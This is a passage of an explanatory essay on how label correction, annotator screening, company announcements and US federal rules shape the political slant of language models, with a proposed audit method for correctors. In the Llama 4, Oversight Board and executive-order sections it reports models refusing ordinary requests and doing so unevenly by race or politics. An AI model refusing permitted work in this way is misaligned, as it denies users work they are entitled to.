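None of these studies isolates the effect of label correction on a model's politics. Santurkar and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, which changed the example answers, the preference labels, any corrections to them and the training method together. Fulay and colleagues trained on facts instead of preferences, and Christian and colleagues changed the starting model. Ali and colleagues changed the raters and the rule for combining their ratings, but measured toxicity and emotional awareness rather than politics. The earlier experiment in which a reward model flipped up to a quarter of the labels compared training on the original and corrected labels, but measured only the overall quality of the answers.

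Suppose a base model is 1 point closer to liberals than to conservatives on some agreed measure. That gap grows to 3 points after training on the annotators' original labels, or to 6 points after training on the corrected labels. The annotators' labels and the training method account for 2 points of the increase, and the correction accounts for the other 3. An outsider who tests only the base model and the finished model would see a 5-point increase and might attribute all of it to left-leaning annotators.

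If the model trained on the original labels had been 8 points closer to liberals, the finished model would be the same, but the correction would have reduced the skew by 2 points. Only someone with both sets of labels could tell the two cases apart. They would also need to repeat the comparison with more than one base model, because the same correction may move an already left-leaning model less than a neutral one.

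## Company and government attempts to correct political slant

Developers rarely publish the information outsiders would need to measure a correction's political effect. But their appendices and release notes, along with government orders and contract rules, can show who decided what counted as bias and what rule they applied.

### How OpenAI chose its annotators

OpenAI described its choice of annotators for InstructGPT in unusual detail. According to the appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers judged candidates in four ways:

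1. Candidates flagged sensitive texts, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, judgemental and political material. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
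4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for 75% agreement on the first two tests and a rating of 6 on the third, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective. They wanted a team that could recognise offence against many groups. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked the fourth question instead.

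People who vote differently may well agree that a post about abortion is sensitive, since flagging it does not require an opinion on abortion. They are less likely to agree about which posts are toxic or judgemental. Suppose a candidate agrees with the researchers on 85% of ordinary items but only 40% of politically disputed ones. If disputed items make up 20% of the test, the candidate's overall agreement is 76%, just above the cutoff. If they make up 30%, it is 71.5%, below the cutoff. A candidate who shares the researchers' outlook and agrees with them on 85% of both kinds of item passes either way. The paper does not report what share of the test is political.

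A screen like this selects annotators by the researchers' standard before labelling begins. The people it rejects contribute no labels, so a later comparison of labels before and after correction would miss its effect. Because of cost, OpenAI also had only one annotator label most of its comparisons, so there is no disagreement between annotators to examine in those cases.

OpenAI hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers without screening them, and used them only for evaluation. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened annotators did. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. If the screen had selected like-minded people, one would expect the screened group to agree more often.

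That is reassuring about ordinary requests but is weak evidence about politics, because only 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data had sensitive content and 7.7% asked for opinions. The two groups could have differed sharply on those prompts without changing the totals much. OpenAI's survey of its annotators, which 19 people answered, reported their gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education but not their politics. Only 17% were American, so US party labels might not have meant much to the others.

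The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, by proxy, to OpenAI's. They had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with a clear answer. An instruction about how to treat disputed claims on policing or gender could affect a model in the same way, although hedging itself favours neither party. It is unknown whether any such instruction contributed to the liberal shift in a later OpenAI model.

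### How models describe political figures

If makers' standards shape their models, models from different makers should describe the same political figures differently. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, tested this with 19 models and 3,991 politically relevant people, including activists, generals and writers. They first asked a model to describe a person. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the description portrayed the person. They ran the tests in up to six languages in November and December 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

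The researchers tagged each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. The averages differed mainly along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Western models rated people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively favorably. Buyl and colleagues also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated higher by the widest margins were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated higher by the widest margins were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

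Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive values more than the other American models did, and xAI's Grok was more positive than the others about people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The study deliberately has no neutral point, so these results only describe the models relative to each other.

The models match their makers less closely than the paper's title suggests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, and few people would group the companies that way. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the models align with what are "commonly perceived" to be their creators' views. This compares the models with their creators' reputations, which may be inaccurate. De Bie also said that the effects may be fairly small in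 isolation.

Even an exact match would not show what caused it. Suppose a Chinese model describes a Hong Kong activist unfavourably. The model may have learned this from Chinese-language news or from annotators who preferred unfavourable descriptions. A corrector may have overruled annotators who preferred favourable ones, or the company may have added a filter to comply with the law. Buyl and colleagues saw only the finished model's answers, which could be identical in all these cases. They did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

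The same model gave different ratings in different languages, so its maker's outlook, which stayed the same, cannot be the only cause. The designers of Teuken, a small German model, wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and its answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers towards the progressive end. That aim may explain the result, but so may the training text they chose.

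Governments may also influence models. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared how often models refused to write flyers and poems critical of governments in different jurisdictions. The Board warns that products built on many major models could be inadvertently spreading some governments' restrictions on speech. It says the refusals "may reflect" those governments' efforts, but testing finished models cannot confirm this.

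### Meta's changes to Llama 4

Some companies have announced corrections in the other direction. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics. It said it wanted Llama to articulate both sides of such issues without favouring either, and reported these improvements over Llama 3.3:

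- Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, down from 7%.
- "Unequal response refusals" fell below 1% on a set of debated questions. Meta did not define the term, but it presumably means refusing a request from one side and granting the equivalent request from the other.
- Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok.

Meta's aim is known, but it did not publish the questions, say who or what judged the answers, or explain what it had changed in training, so its rule for making corrections is unknown. The announcement says Meta used Llama models to remove more than half of one set of training data because the examples were too easy, not to correct political slant.

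The figure for strong lean also lacks a direction. In this invented example, an earlier model gives ten strongly slanted answers in every hundred, and each possible successor gives five:

| Invented example | Strong left lean | Strong right lean |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 8 | 2 |
| Successor A | 4 | 1 |
| Successor B | 5 | 0 |
| Successor C | 0 | 5 |

Meta could truthfully say that any of the three successors had halved the rate of slanted answers. Successor A has a weaker version of the old slant, B's remaining slant is entirely to the left, and C's is entirely to the right. The comparison with Grok doesn't show which way a model leans either, since two models with opposite slants could give slanted answers at a similar rate.

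A study described in Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, independently supports Meta's premise. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Their agreement is more persuasive than a complaint from one party would be, but the study measured perception, so it cannot show which answers were inaccurate.

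Meta's explanation is less secure. The company attributed the lean to "the types of training data available on the internet". Left-leaning documents do outnumber right-leaning ones in the open collections that Ceron and colleagues sampled, but the imbalance was even larger in the tuning data. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, and on most tests most of them came out left of centre. Five base models did not, but their answers were too incoherent for Rozado to draw a conclusion, so this result is not good evidence against Meta's explanation. Rozado also moved models to chosen political positions with modest amounts of extra training data. Meta could therefore have changed Llama's answers without changing the internet text it blamed, so a change in the answers would not show that the text had caused the lean.

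404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* criticized Meta for concentrating on left-leaning bias despite a large body of research showing that AI systems discriminate by race, gender and nationality. Experts consulted for Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought Meta was catering to the right more than pursuing neutrality. Gizmodo's *Meta says its latest AI model is less woke* noted that Meta had not disclosed Llama's training data.

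The last complaint is the most useful. Meta's motives are hard to establish, and a company with bad motives can still make a good correction. Correcting a left-leaning model rightward is also not suspicious in itself. The correction's fairness depends on whether Meta would have treated an equally slanted right-leaning answer the same way, and checking that would require the test questions and the graded answers.

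### The plan to rewrite Grok's training text

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, went further and proposed correcting the text a model first learns from. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Musk was frustrated with Grok's answers. He wrote that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain on the result. He also asked for "divisive facts", which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that he asked users of his social network X to post them as replies.

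These posts describe a plan but don't establish that xAI carried it out. The measurements of Grok mentioned above don't test the plan either, because both predate the posts. Buyl and colleagues questioned Grok 1.5 in late 2024, and Meta published its comparison in April 2025.

The plan relied on Grok to correct its own training data. Musk complained that there was "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data, but the version of Grok doing the rewriting would presumably be such a model. If it had absorbed the errors, it would probably leave many of them in place. If xAI first gave it instructions on what to count as an error, whoever wrote them would set the standard for correction. The reward model that flipped labels in its own training data was similarly circular, but the researchers could compare the old labels with the new. Anyone checking a rewritten corpus would also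 need the original text.

Checking that each "divisive fact" is true would not make the collection balanced. Suppose there are 1,000 politically embarrassing facts, half of them embarrassing to the left and half to the right. If users submit 400 of the first kind and 100 of the second, a perfect fact-checker would approve all 500, and the model would train on four facts that embarrass the left for every one that embarrasses the right. Since people mostly use "politically incorrect" for statements that offend progressives, the wording of the request probably encouraged this kind of imbalance. A request for facts that conservatives prefer to avoid would have encouraged the opposite imbalance.

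### The US order on "woke AI"

A month later, on July 23, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on race, gender and similar subjects.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about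 them.

That last rule depends on what the developer intended and disclosed. A company that corrected its labels one-sidedly without noticing would not have broken it, and one that did so on purpose might comply by saying so. The order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. The order does not specify a reference group or a measure of skew, so two officials could read the same answers and disagree about whether they were neutral.

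The order gives three examples of the problem, without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Historical records are enough to show the error, and if the order is right that the developer had trained the model to put diversity ahead of accuracy, this is a clear case of a correction that went too far. Another model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for other races. Because the requests differed only in race, this is good evidence of a double standard, whatever one thinks of DEI. The third example is a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would find that answer absurd, but it can't be checked against records because it is a moral judgement.

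The order's definition of DEI mixes the same kinds of fault. It covers suppressing facts about race or sex, which evidence can expose, but also "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some research on hiring discrimination uses these concepts, so an agency's model would have to mention them to summarise that research accurately. Officials might disagree about whether such a summary is truth-seeking or dogma.

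All three examples, and every concept on the list, concern faults that conservatives associate with the left. Models' faults may have leaned that way, but three anecdotes are too few to show how often they did. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A vendor that heard this would have reason to worry more about answers that seemed too progressive than about equally slanted conservative ones.

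### What vendors have to disclose

On December 11, 2025, Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued the detailed rules to agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI", so as written it applies equally to dogmas of the left and the right.

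For every new language-model contract, agencies must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about:

- training steps that affect factual accuracy, and system prompts
- the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block
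- the results and methods of tests for political bias, for example with pairs of prompts
- training that took place abroad, and changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government

Tests for political bias are optional under the OMB memo, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated the memo when it reported that vendors are directed to measure and disclose political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such tests of their own models, but a vendor could meet the memo's minimum requirements without one.

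Neither list mentions annotators, labelling guidelines or changes to labels. A vendor could supply everything on both lists without revealing that it had screened annotators by their agreement with its staff, or that a corrector had overruled one side more than the other. The item about governments may require a vendor to report a change it made to satisfy a foreign regulator or a US state, but it does not cover a change made to satisfy the federal government.

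Agencies should make compliance with the relevant contract terms a condition of eligibility and payment. Under the order, a vendor that fails to fix a violation within a reasonable time can lose the contract and has to pay for removing its model. An agency's staff therefore decide, case by case, which answers are biased. The rules do not apply to models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences or to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them to the latter. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, while the order has no expiry date.

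The case for the policy is that a government must choose its software by some standard, and accuracy is a reasonable one. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI products but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to an agenda. It also directs the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors comply in different ways. This is a fair defence of the truth-seeking principle, which few people of any party would oppose, but a weaker defence of the neutrality principle, because people disagree about what "neutrality" means.

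In Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, critics contrast Trump's order with President Biden's, which warned that AI could deepen inequities and called for accountability to prevent unlawful discrimination. Trump described that emphasis on equity as toxic ideology. Both administrations presented their policies as correcting bias, and a developer that had adjusted its labels to satisfy Biden's might have had to reverse some of those changes to satisfy Trump's.

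Buyl and colleagues argue that rules enforcing neutrality are open to political abuse because neutrality is so poorly defined. They would rather have governments require openness about design choices and prevent a few models from dominating. De Bie compares this to the press, which democracies keep free and plural without requiring each newspaper to be neutral. The memo is closer to this position than Trump's language suggests, since it mostly requires disclosure. But AI companies risk losing federal contracts if an official finds their models ideological, a risk newspapers do not usually face over their coverage.

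Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to revise those contracts only to the extent practicable, at the latest before extending them. Self-evaluation is the more serious weakness, because a vendor that writes the test questions, chooses the grader and reports the score can repeat the political assumptions that shaped its training labels at every step and still sincerely report that its model is neutral.

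## How to audit a correction procedure for one-sidedness

A vendor can sincerely report that its model is neutral while its corrector overrules one political side more readily than the other. To detect this, an auditor has to examine the corrections as well as the finished model. No published source sets out a complete way to do so, and the procedure below is a synthesis of methods that researchers have used on annotators, social media moderation and chatbots:

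1. Log every change, with its reason and the corrector who made it.
2. Have independent coders mark which political side each original label favours.
3. Compare how often the corrector overturned labels favouring each side.
4. Give the corrector mirrored pairs.
5. Have a panel of correctors with different politics judge the same labels.
6. Test the corrector on items with settled answers.
7. Train one model with the corrections and another without them, and compare the two.

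### Logging the changes

For each label, the developer should record the original, any replacement, the annotator, the corrector, the date, the stated reason and how the label came to the corrector's attention. The record should include labels that the corrector reviewed and kept, because overturn rates can't be calculated without them. Suppose a corrector overturned 180 labels favouring the left and 110 favouring the right. If the corrector reviewed 1,000 of each, the overturn rates are 18% and 11%. If the corrector reviewed 1,800 labels favouring the left and 1,000 favouring the right, the rates are 10% and 11%, and the corrector no longer appears harsher on labels favouring the left.

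How labels are selected for correction matters because the selection can be one-sided even if the corrector is fair. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write corrections to other users' posts through a system called Community Notes, and any user can request a note on a post. *Request a Note* (2025) examined 98,685 posts that had received such requests. Users requested notes on more posts by Democrats, while the volunteers more often wrote notes on posts by Republicans. Someone who saw only the finished notes could not tell how these two choices had combined. A similar selection occurs when a developer's software sends the corrector only some of the labels, such as those that differ from another model's labels.

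Public datasets seldom allow an auditor to check whether one corrector, or one batch of work, accounts for most of the overturned labels. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), they typically contain the prompt, the answers and the annotator's choice, and often the time. They do not reliably identify the annotator, and often lack records of who received which tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk want such records to test a different hypothesis, that stressful working conditions push many annotators' preferences in the same direction, but an auditor could use them too.

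An auditor can also use the log to find a corrector who writes "partisan" beside one side's labels and "misread the guideline" beside similar labels from the other. But correctors write their own reasons, and almost any change can be described as fixing a misreading. The log also omits candidates who failed a screening test like OpenAI's, so an auditor would need the screening results too.

### Deciding which side a label favours

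Coders have to look at the post and its label together, because different labels on the same post favour different sides. For example, marking an insult to a left-wing politician as "abusive" favours the left, while marking it "acceptable" favours the right. The coders should not see what the corrector did, because a coder who distrusts the corrector might read a political meaning into the changes.

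The coders who judge which side each label favours should come from both political sides, work separately, and be able to answer "neither", because many labels favour neither side. Suppose they agree that 1,000 labels favour the left and 1,000 favour the right, and the corrector overturned 18% of the first group and 11% of the second. They disagree about another 400, of which the corrector overturned 80. Without the disputed labels, the gap in overturn rates is 7 points. Counting them all as left-favouring raises it to 7.6 points, and counting them all as right-favouring lowers it to 4.4. If the auditor could assign each disputed label to either side, the gap could be anything from 16 points to −4, at which point right-favouring labels are overturned more often. A large number of disputed labels can therefore make the comparison worthless.

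Coders will also miss labels whose political effect is indirect, as with the conversations about music that shifted GPT-4.1's political answers.

### Comparing overturn rates

Take the 1,000 labels favouring each side and leave out the disputed ones. The gap of 7 points has a 95% confidence interval of

$$0.07 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18\times 0.82}{1000}+\frac{0.11\times 0.89}{1000}},$$

which is about 4 to 10 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The arithmetic would be the same if the corrector had overturned more of the right's labels.

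The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but a corrector's decisions usually aren't. Someone who decides that quoting a slur is harmless will apply that view to every post that quotes one. If the labels came in batches of 20, each on a single subject, with a correlation of 0.1 between decisions in a batch, the interval would widen to about 2 to 12 points. An auditor who ignores this correlation will too often find one-sidedness that isn't there.

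The gap can also arise from the mixture of topics. Suppose the corrector overturns 25% of labels about immigration and 5% of labels about taxation, whichever side they favour. If 65% of the left-favouring labels and 30% of the right-favouring ones concern immigration, the overall rates are

$$0.65\times 25\% + 0.35\times 5\% = 18\%,\qquad 0.30\times 25\% + 0.70\times 5\% = 11\%.$$

This reproduces the whole gap, although the corrector treats the two sides identically on each topic. Comparing rates within topics would show this, but not whether the corrector had good reason to be five times as strict about immigration, which mainly affects the left's labels in this example.

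Equal overturn rates for the two political sides don't prove that a corrector is even-handed. A corrector who knows that the auditor will compare these rates can equalise them by overturning some correct labels on the side with fewer mistakes.

### Whether a gap proves bias

People who believe a corrector is biased often point to unequal results, and its defenders reply that one side made more mistakes. Researchers have studied this dispute most closely on social media, where companies suspend accounts and attach warnings to posts.

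MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a study in Nature by Mosleh, Yang and colleagues. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared a hashtag supporting Joe Biden or Donald Trump in October 2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 4.5% of the Biden group and 19.6% of the Trump group.

Mosleh and colleagues then examined what these users had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By those ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. Fact-checkers might lean left, so the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the result was similar. They found the same association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets covering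 16 countries.

A policy that suspended people for sharing low-quality news, regardless of their politics, would therefore have suspended more of the Trump group. Rand, one of the researchers, says the point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them. This is a good argument that unequal suspensions do not prove bias, but, as the researchers accept, it does not show that Twitter was fair. Twitter might still have been harsher on one group's users than on equally careless users in the other, even if the ratios matched.

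Critics can also object that which side offends more depends on the offence chosen. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, studied which messages from members of Congress more than 13 million Twitter users shared between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as relatively more toxic, though the classifier makes errors. So an even-handed rule against low-quality news might affect more conservatives, while an even-handed rule against toxicity might affect more liberals. A developer that enforced only one of these rules would create a political gap through that choice.

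Community Notes provides a test without professional fact-checkers. A note counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other both rate it well. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 proposed notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024:

| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
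|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that users rated helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 30% | 70% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. When the researchers used a single method to infer each user's party, the ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method. Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample from X, so the difference did not arise simply because Republicans posted more.

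Volunteers' notes on Republicans' posts succeeded more often than notes on Democrats' posts. If the volunteers had merely been harder on Republicans, one would expect more of those notes to fail. Renault and colleagues conclude that the volunteers' politics cannot explain the gap, which is reasonable but somewhat too strong. A few blatant falsehoods could raise one side's success rate even if volunteers were also unfair to that side's borderline posts. The random sample also covered posts of all kinds, not just the political or widely read ones that are likely to attract notes. And nobody knows how many misleading posts by either party received no note, so the selection described in *Request a Note* could matter here.

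Both studies support the conclusion that, in label correction, a gap in overturn rates is a reason to investigate but is evidence of one-sidedness only if the labels compared were equally faulty. In the remaining steps, the auditor tries to find such labels.

### Mirrored pairs in the corrector's queue

The auditor attaches the same label to both posts in a mirrored pair and checks whether the corrector treats them alike, without needing to know which label is right. The corrector should receive the two posts on different days, mixed in with ordinary work, because a corrector who recognises a test can be more careful during it.

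Suppose the auditor submits 200 pairs and the corrector makes the same decision on both halves of 170. In 22 of the other 30 pairs, the corrector overturns only the label favouring the left, and in 8 only the label favouring the right. A corrector with no political preference would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.6% of the time. The 170 matching pairs do not affect this calculation, but they show that the double standard affects a small part of the work.

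If a corrector treats the labels on two mirror-image posts differently, that is good evidence of a double standard, provided both political sides accept that the posts are equivalent. The auditor should therefore have people from each side approve the pairs beforehand, and report disputed pairs separately. Many real posts have no convincing mirror image, so this test can't cover them. A corrector can also pass by making the same mistakes about both sides, and testing it only on insults doesn't show how it handles statistics on crime.

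### A panel with different politics

An auditor can test how far the results depend on who made the corrections by having a panel of correctors with different politics repeat the work. The panel should judge a random sample of the original labels without seeing the first corrector's decisions. The sample has to include labels the first corrector kept, because a corrector can favour one side by not correcting errors that help it.

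In the running example, the corrector overturned 180 of the left-favouring labels and 110 of the right-favouring ones. The right interpretation depends on how many the panel considers mistaken:

| Mistaken labels favouring the left | Mistaken labels favouring the right | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 170 (17%) | 100 (10%) | The difference in mistakes is as large as the difference in overturned labels |
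| 140 (14%) | 140 (14%) | The corrector overturned at least 40 sound labels favouring the left and kept at least 30 mistaken ones favouring the right |
| 250 (25%) | 100 (10%) | The corrector kept at least 70 mistaken labels favouring the left and overturned at least 10 sound ones favouring the right |

If the panel finds error rates of 17% in the left's labels and 10% in the right's, that difference is enough to explain the gap in overturn rates. If it finds 25% and 10%, the corrector was too lenient towards the left, despite overturning more of the left's labels. An audit based on overturn rates alone would have found the opposite bias.

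Matching totals are still not proof of fairness, because the corrector and the panel may have picked out different labels. Both of these invented correctors overturn 180 and 110 labels, and the panel finds 170 and 100 mistaken in each case:

| Labels overturned | Corrector 1 | Corrector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken, favouring the left | 153 of 170 (90%) | 170 of 170 (100%) |
| Mistaken, favouring the right | 90 of 100 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
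| Sound, favouring the left | 27 of 830 (3%) | 10 of 830 (1%) |
| Sound, favouring the right | 20 of 900 (2%) | 60 of 900 (7%) |

Corrector 1 is about equally accurate for both sides. Corrector 2 leaves half of the mistakes that favour the right uncorrected, but it also overturns more of the correct labels that favour the right, so the two faults cancel in the totals. They would not cancel in a model trained on those labels if the uncorrected mistakes were about crime and the overturned labels were about abortion.

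The panel's own figures need the same scrutiny. A panel with equal numbers from each side might find that 17% of the left-favouring labels and 10% of the right-favouring ones were mistaken. Its members may agree on those figures, or the figures may be averages of two different views. For example, the left-wing members could put them at 12% and 15%, and the right-wing members at 22% and 5%. In that case, nobody has established how many labels were mistaken. Asking members to predict other people's answers would not settle the disagreement, because their predictions can contain false stereotypes. The auditor should publish each group's figures and state the voting rule in advance, since even a balanced panel's verdict depends on it.

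Panels are also expensive, so they may judge few labels. If this panel judged only 200 labels favouring each side, its 7-point difference would have a 95% interval of about 0 to 14 points, which is too wide to tell whether that difference explains the corrector's gap.

Two political groups may not be enough outside the United States. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) points out that X developed Community Notes in a country where a single left–right scale describes political disagreement well, and that researchers have hardly studied how its model of ideology works elsewhere. A German panel drawn only from the SPD and the CDU/CSU could agree on a label that supporters of the AfD, the Greens and Die Linke would all reject, for different reasons.

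### Items with settled answers

When records or measurements settle a question, the auditor doesn't need a panel's opinion. The auditor might collect statements about official crime figures, the wording of laws or politicians' votes, label some correctly and others wrongly, and send them to the corrector. Half the correct answers should favor the left and half the right. A corrector who leaves wrong labels that favor one side but fixes similar ones that favor the other is biased, and differences in values cannot excuse it.

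However, a corrector who is careful about crime figures may still be partisan about what counts as hateful.

Verified labels are often scarce, since experts take time and cost money. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, propose a way to compare annotators using a small set of verified items that none of the annotators has judged. They measure bias as the difference between two groups in the share of true positives that an annotator catches. For political labels, the groups could be posts attacking each party, and the positives could be abusive posts. The method has four steps:

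1. Train a separate model to imitate each annotator.
2. Adjust each model's cutoffs until the number of positive labels it gives, divided by the number the annotator gave, is the same for every annotator and both groups.
3. Have each model label the verified items.
4. Measure each model's bias on those items and rank the annotators accordingly.

The adjustment is necessary because a model adds errors of its own to the ones it copies. Write $c$ for the common ratio in the second step. If the models capture how the annotators decide, then

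$$\frac{\text{share of true positives the model catches}}{\text{share the annotator catches}}=c$$

for every annotator and both groups. Each model's bias is then $c$ times its annotator's bias, so the ranking comes out right even though the sizes may not.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with simulated annotators on public data about incomes, credit, promotions and hospital readmissions, using 400 verified items from each group. They compared it with the usual shortcut, which measures how often an annotator gives each group a positive label. When the simulated annotators were stricter with one group, the shortcut's ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.93 to 0.99, and the new method's at 0.77 to 0.98. In other tests, the annotators gave both groups the right number of positive labels but often gave them to the wrong individuals. The shortcut's correlation fell to between 0.04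 and 0.48, while the new method's was between 0.84 and 0.98.

An auditor could apply the method to correctors by training a model on each corrector's decisions. This would suit a company with several correctors who each handle thousands of different items. But the method only ranks correctors, so it could identify the most biased of five without showing whether any of them is fair. The ranking also depends on the standards of whoever verified the labels, and the method's tests involved no human annotators.

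### Whether accurate and harmless models must lean left

Some people would expect a fair corrector to move a model to the left. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that models must lean left if developers succeed in making them harmless and honest. In practice, harmless means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are progressive concerns. Honest means following the best evidence, and Hagendorff cites research finding that denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. On this view, researchers who treat the lean as a fault are in effect arguing against safe models. Hagendorff considers neutrality neither possible nor desirable, because it would imply indifference to harm.

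If one side makes more false claims about a subject, an accurate corrector will overturn more of that side's labels. This justifies a lean in the corrections only on questions that evidence can settle, and only towards whichever side is right about them.

The argument about harm is weaker. Hagendorff concedes that a conservative approach might also give weight to loyalty, authority and sacredness, but replies that developers do not currently consider these values. The lean is therefore not inevitable, because it results from choices that developers could change. People also disagree about what is harmful. An opponent of abortion and a supporter of abortion rights can each say they want to prevent harm. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports a survey of 3,057 people in which Democrats were more likely to say they would block someone for sharing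 false, nasty or racist content, and Republicans for sharing "woke" content. A corrector who is told to avoid harm therefore cannot know which labels to change until someone has decided whose idea of harm to use.

Hagendorff also cites research linking the left with open-mindedness and reflective thinking, and left-leaning governments with lower inequality and better public health. Even if these findings hold, they are averages and don't show that the left is right about any particular label. When Ditto and colleagues combined experiments on partisan bias, they found no average difference between liberals and conservatives.

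On honesty, Hagendorff relies on Fulay and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on facts preferred left-leaning statements, and suggests the likely reason is agreement with the science on climate and public health. But the researchers had excluded the political content they could find from that training data, and the lean did not appear on every topic. Hagendorff also says the lean appears to come from the later stages of training, whereas Ceron and colleagues found most of the pattern in base models. Hagendorff acknowledges that many studies of models' politics use poor methods.

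If honesty caused the lean, a model should give the same answers to everyone, but several recent models give different people different answers.

### Training with and without the corrections

The last step is to measure how the corrections affect a model. The auditor trains two copies of one base model with identical settings, one on the original labels and one on the corrected labels, and repeats the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. If the corrector deleted labels, the auditor should also train a third copy on the original labels with the same number removed at random. Otherwise the auditor might mistake the effect of having less data for the effect of the corrector's choices.

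This is the only step that could detect an indirect effect like the one from the music conversations, but it is also the most expensive. A developer could reduce the cost by training only reward models and comparing their scores for opposing political statements, though the effect on a finished chatbot might differ. A shift in the model does not show that the corrections were unfair, because correcting wrong labels can move a model in either direction. The auditor therefore has to read this result together with the panel's.

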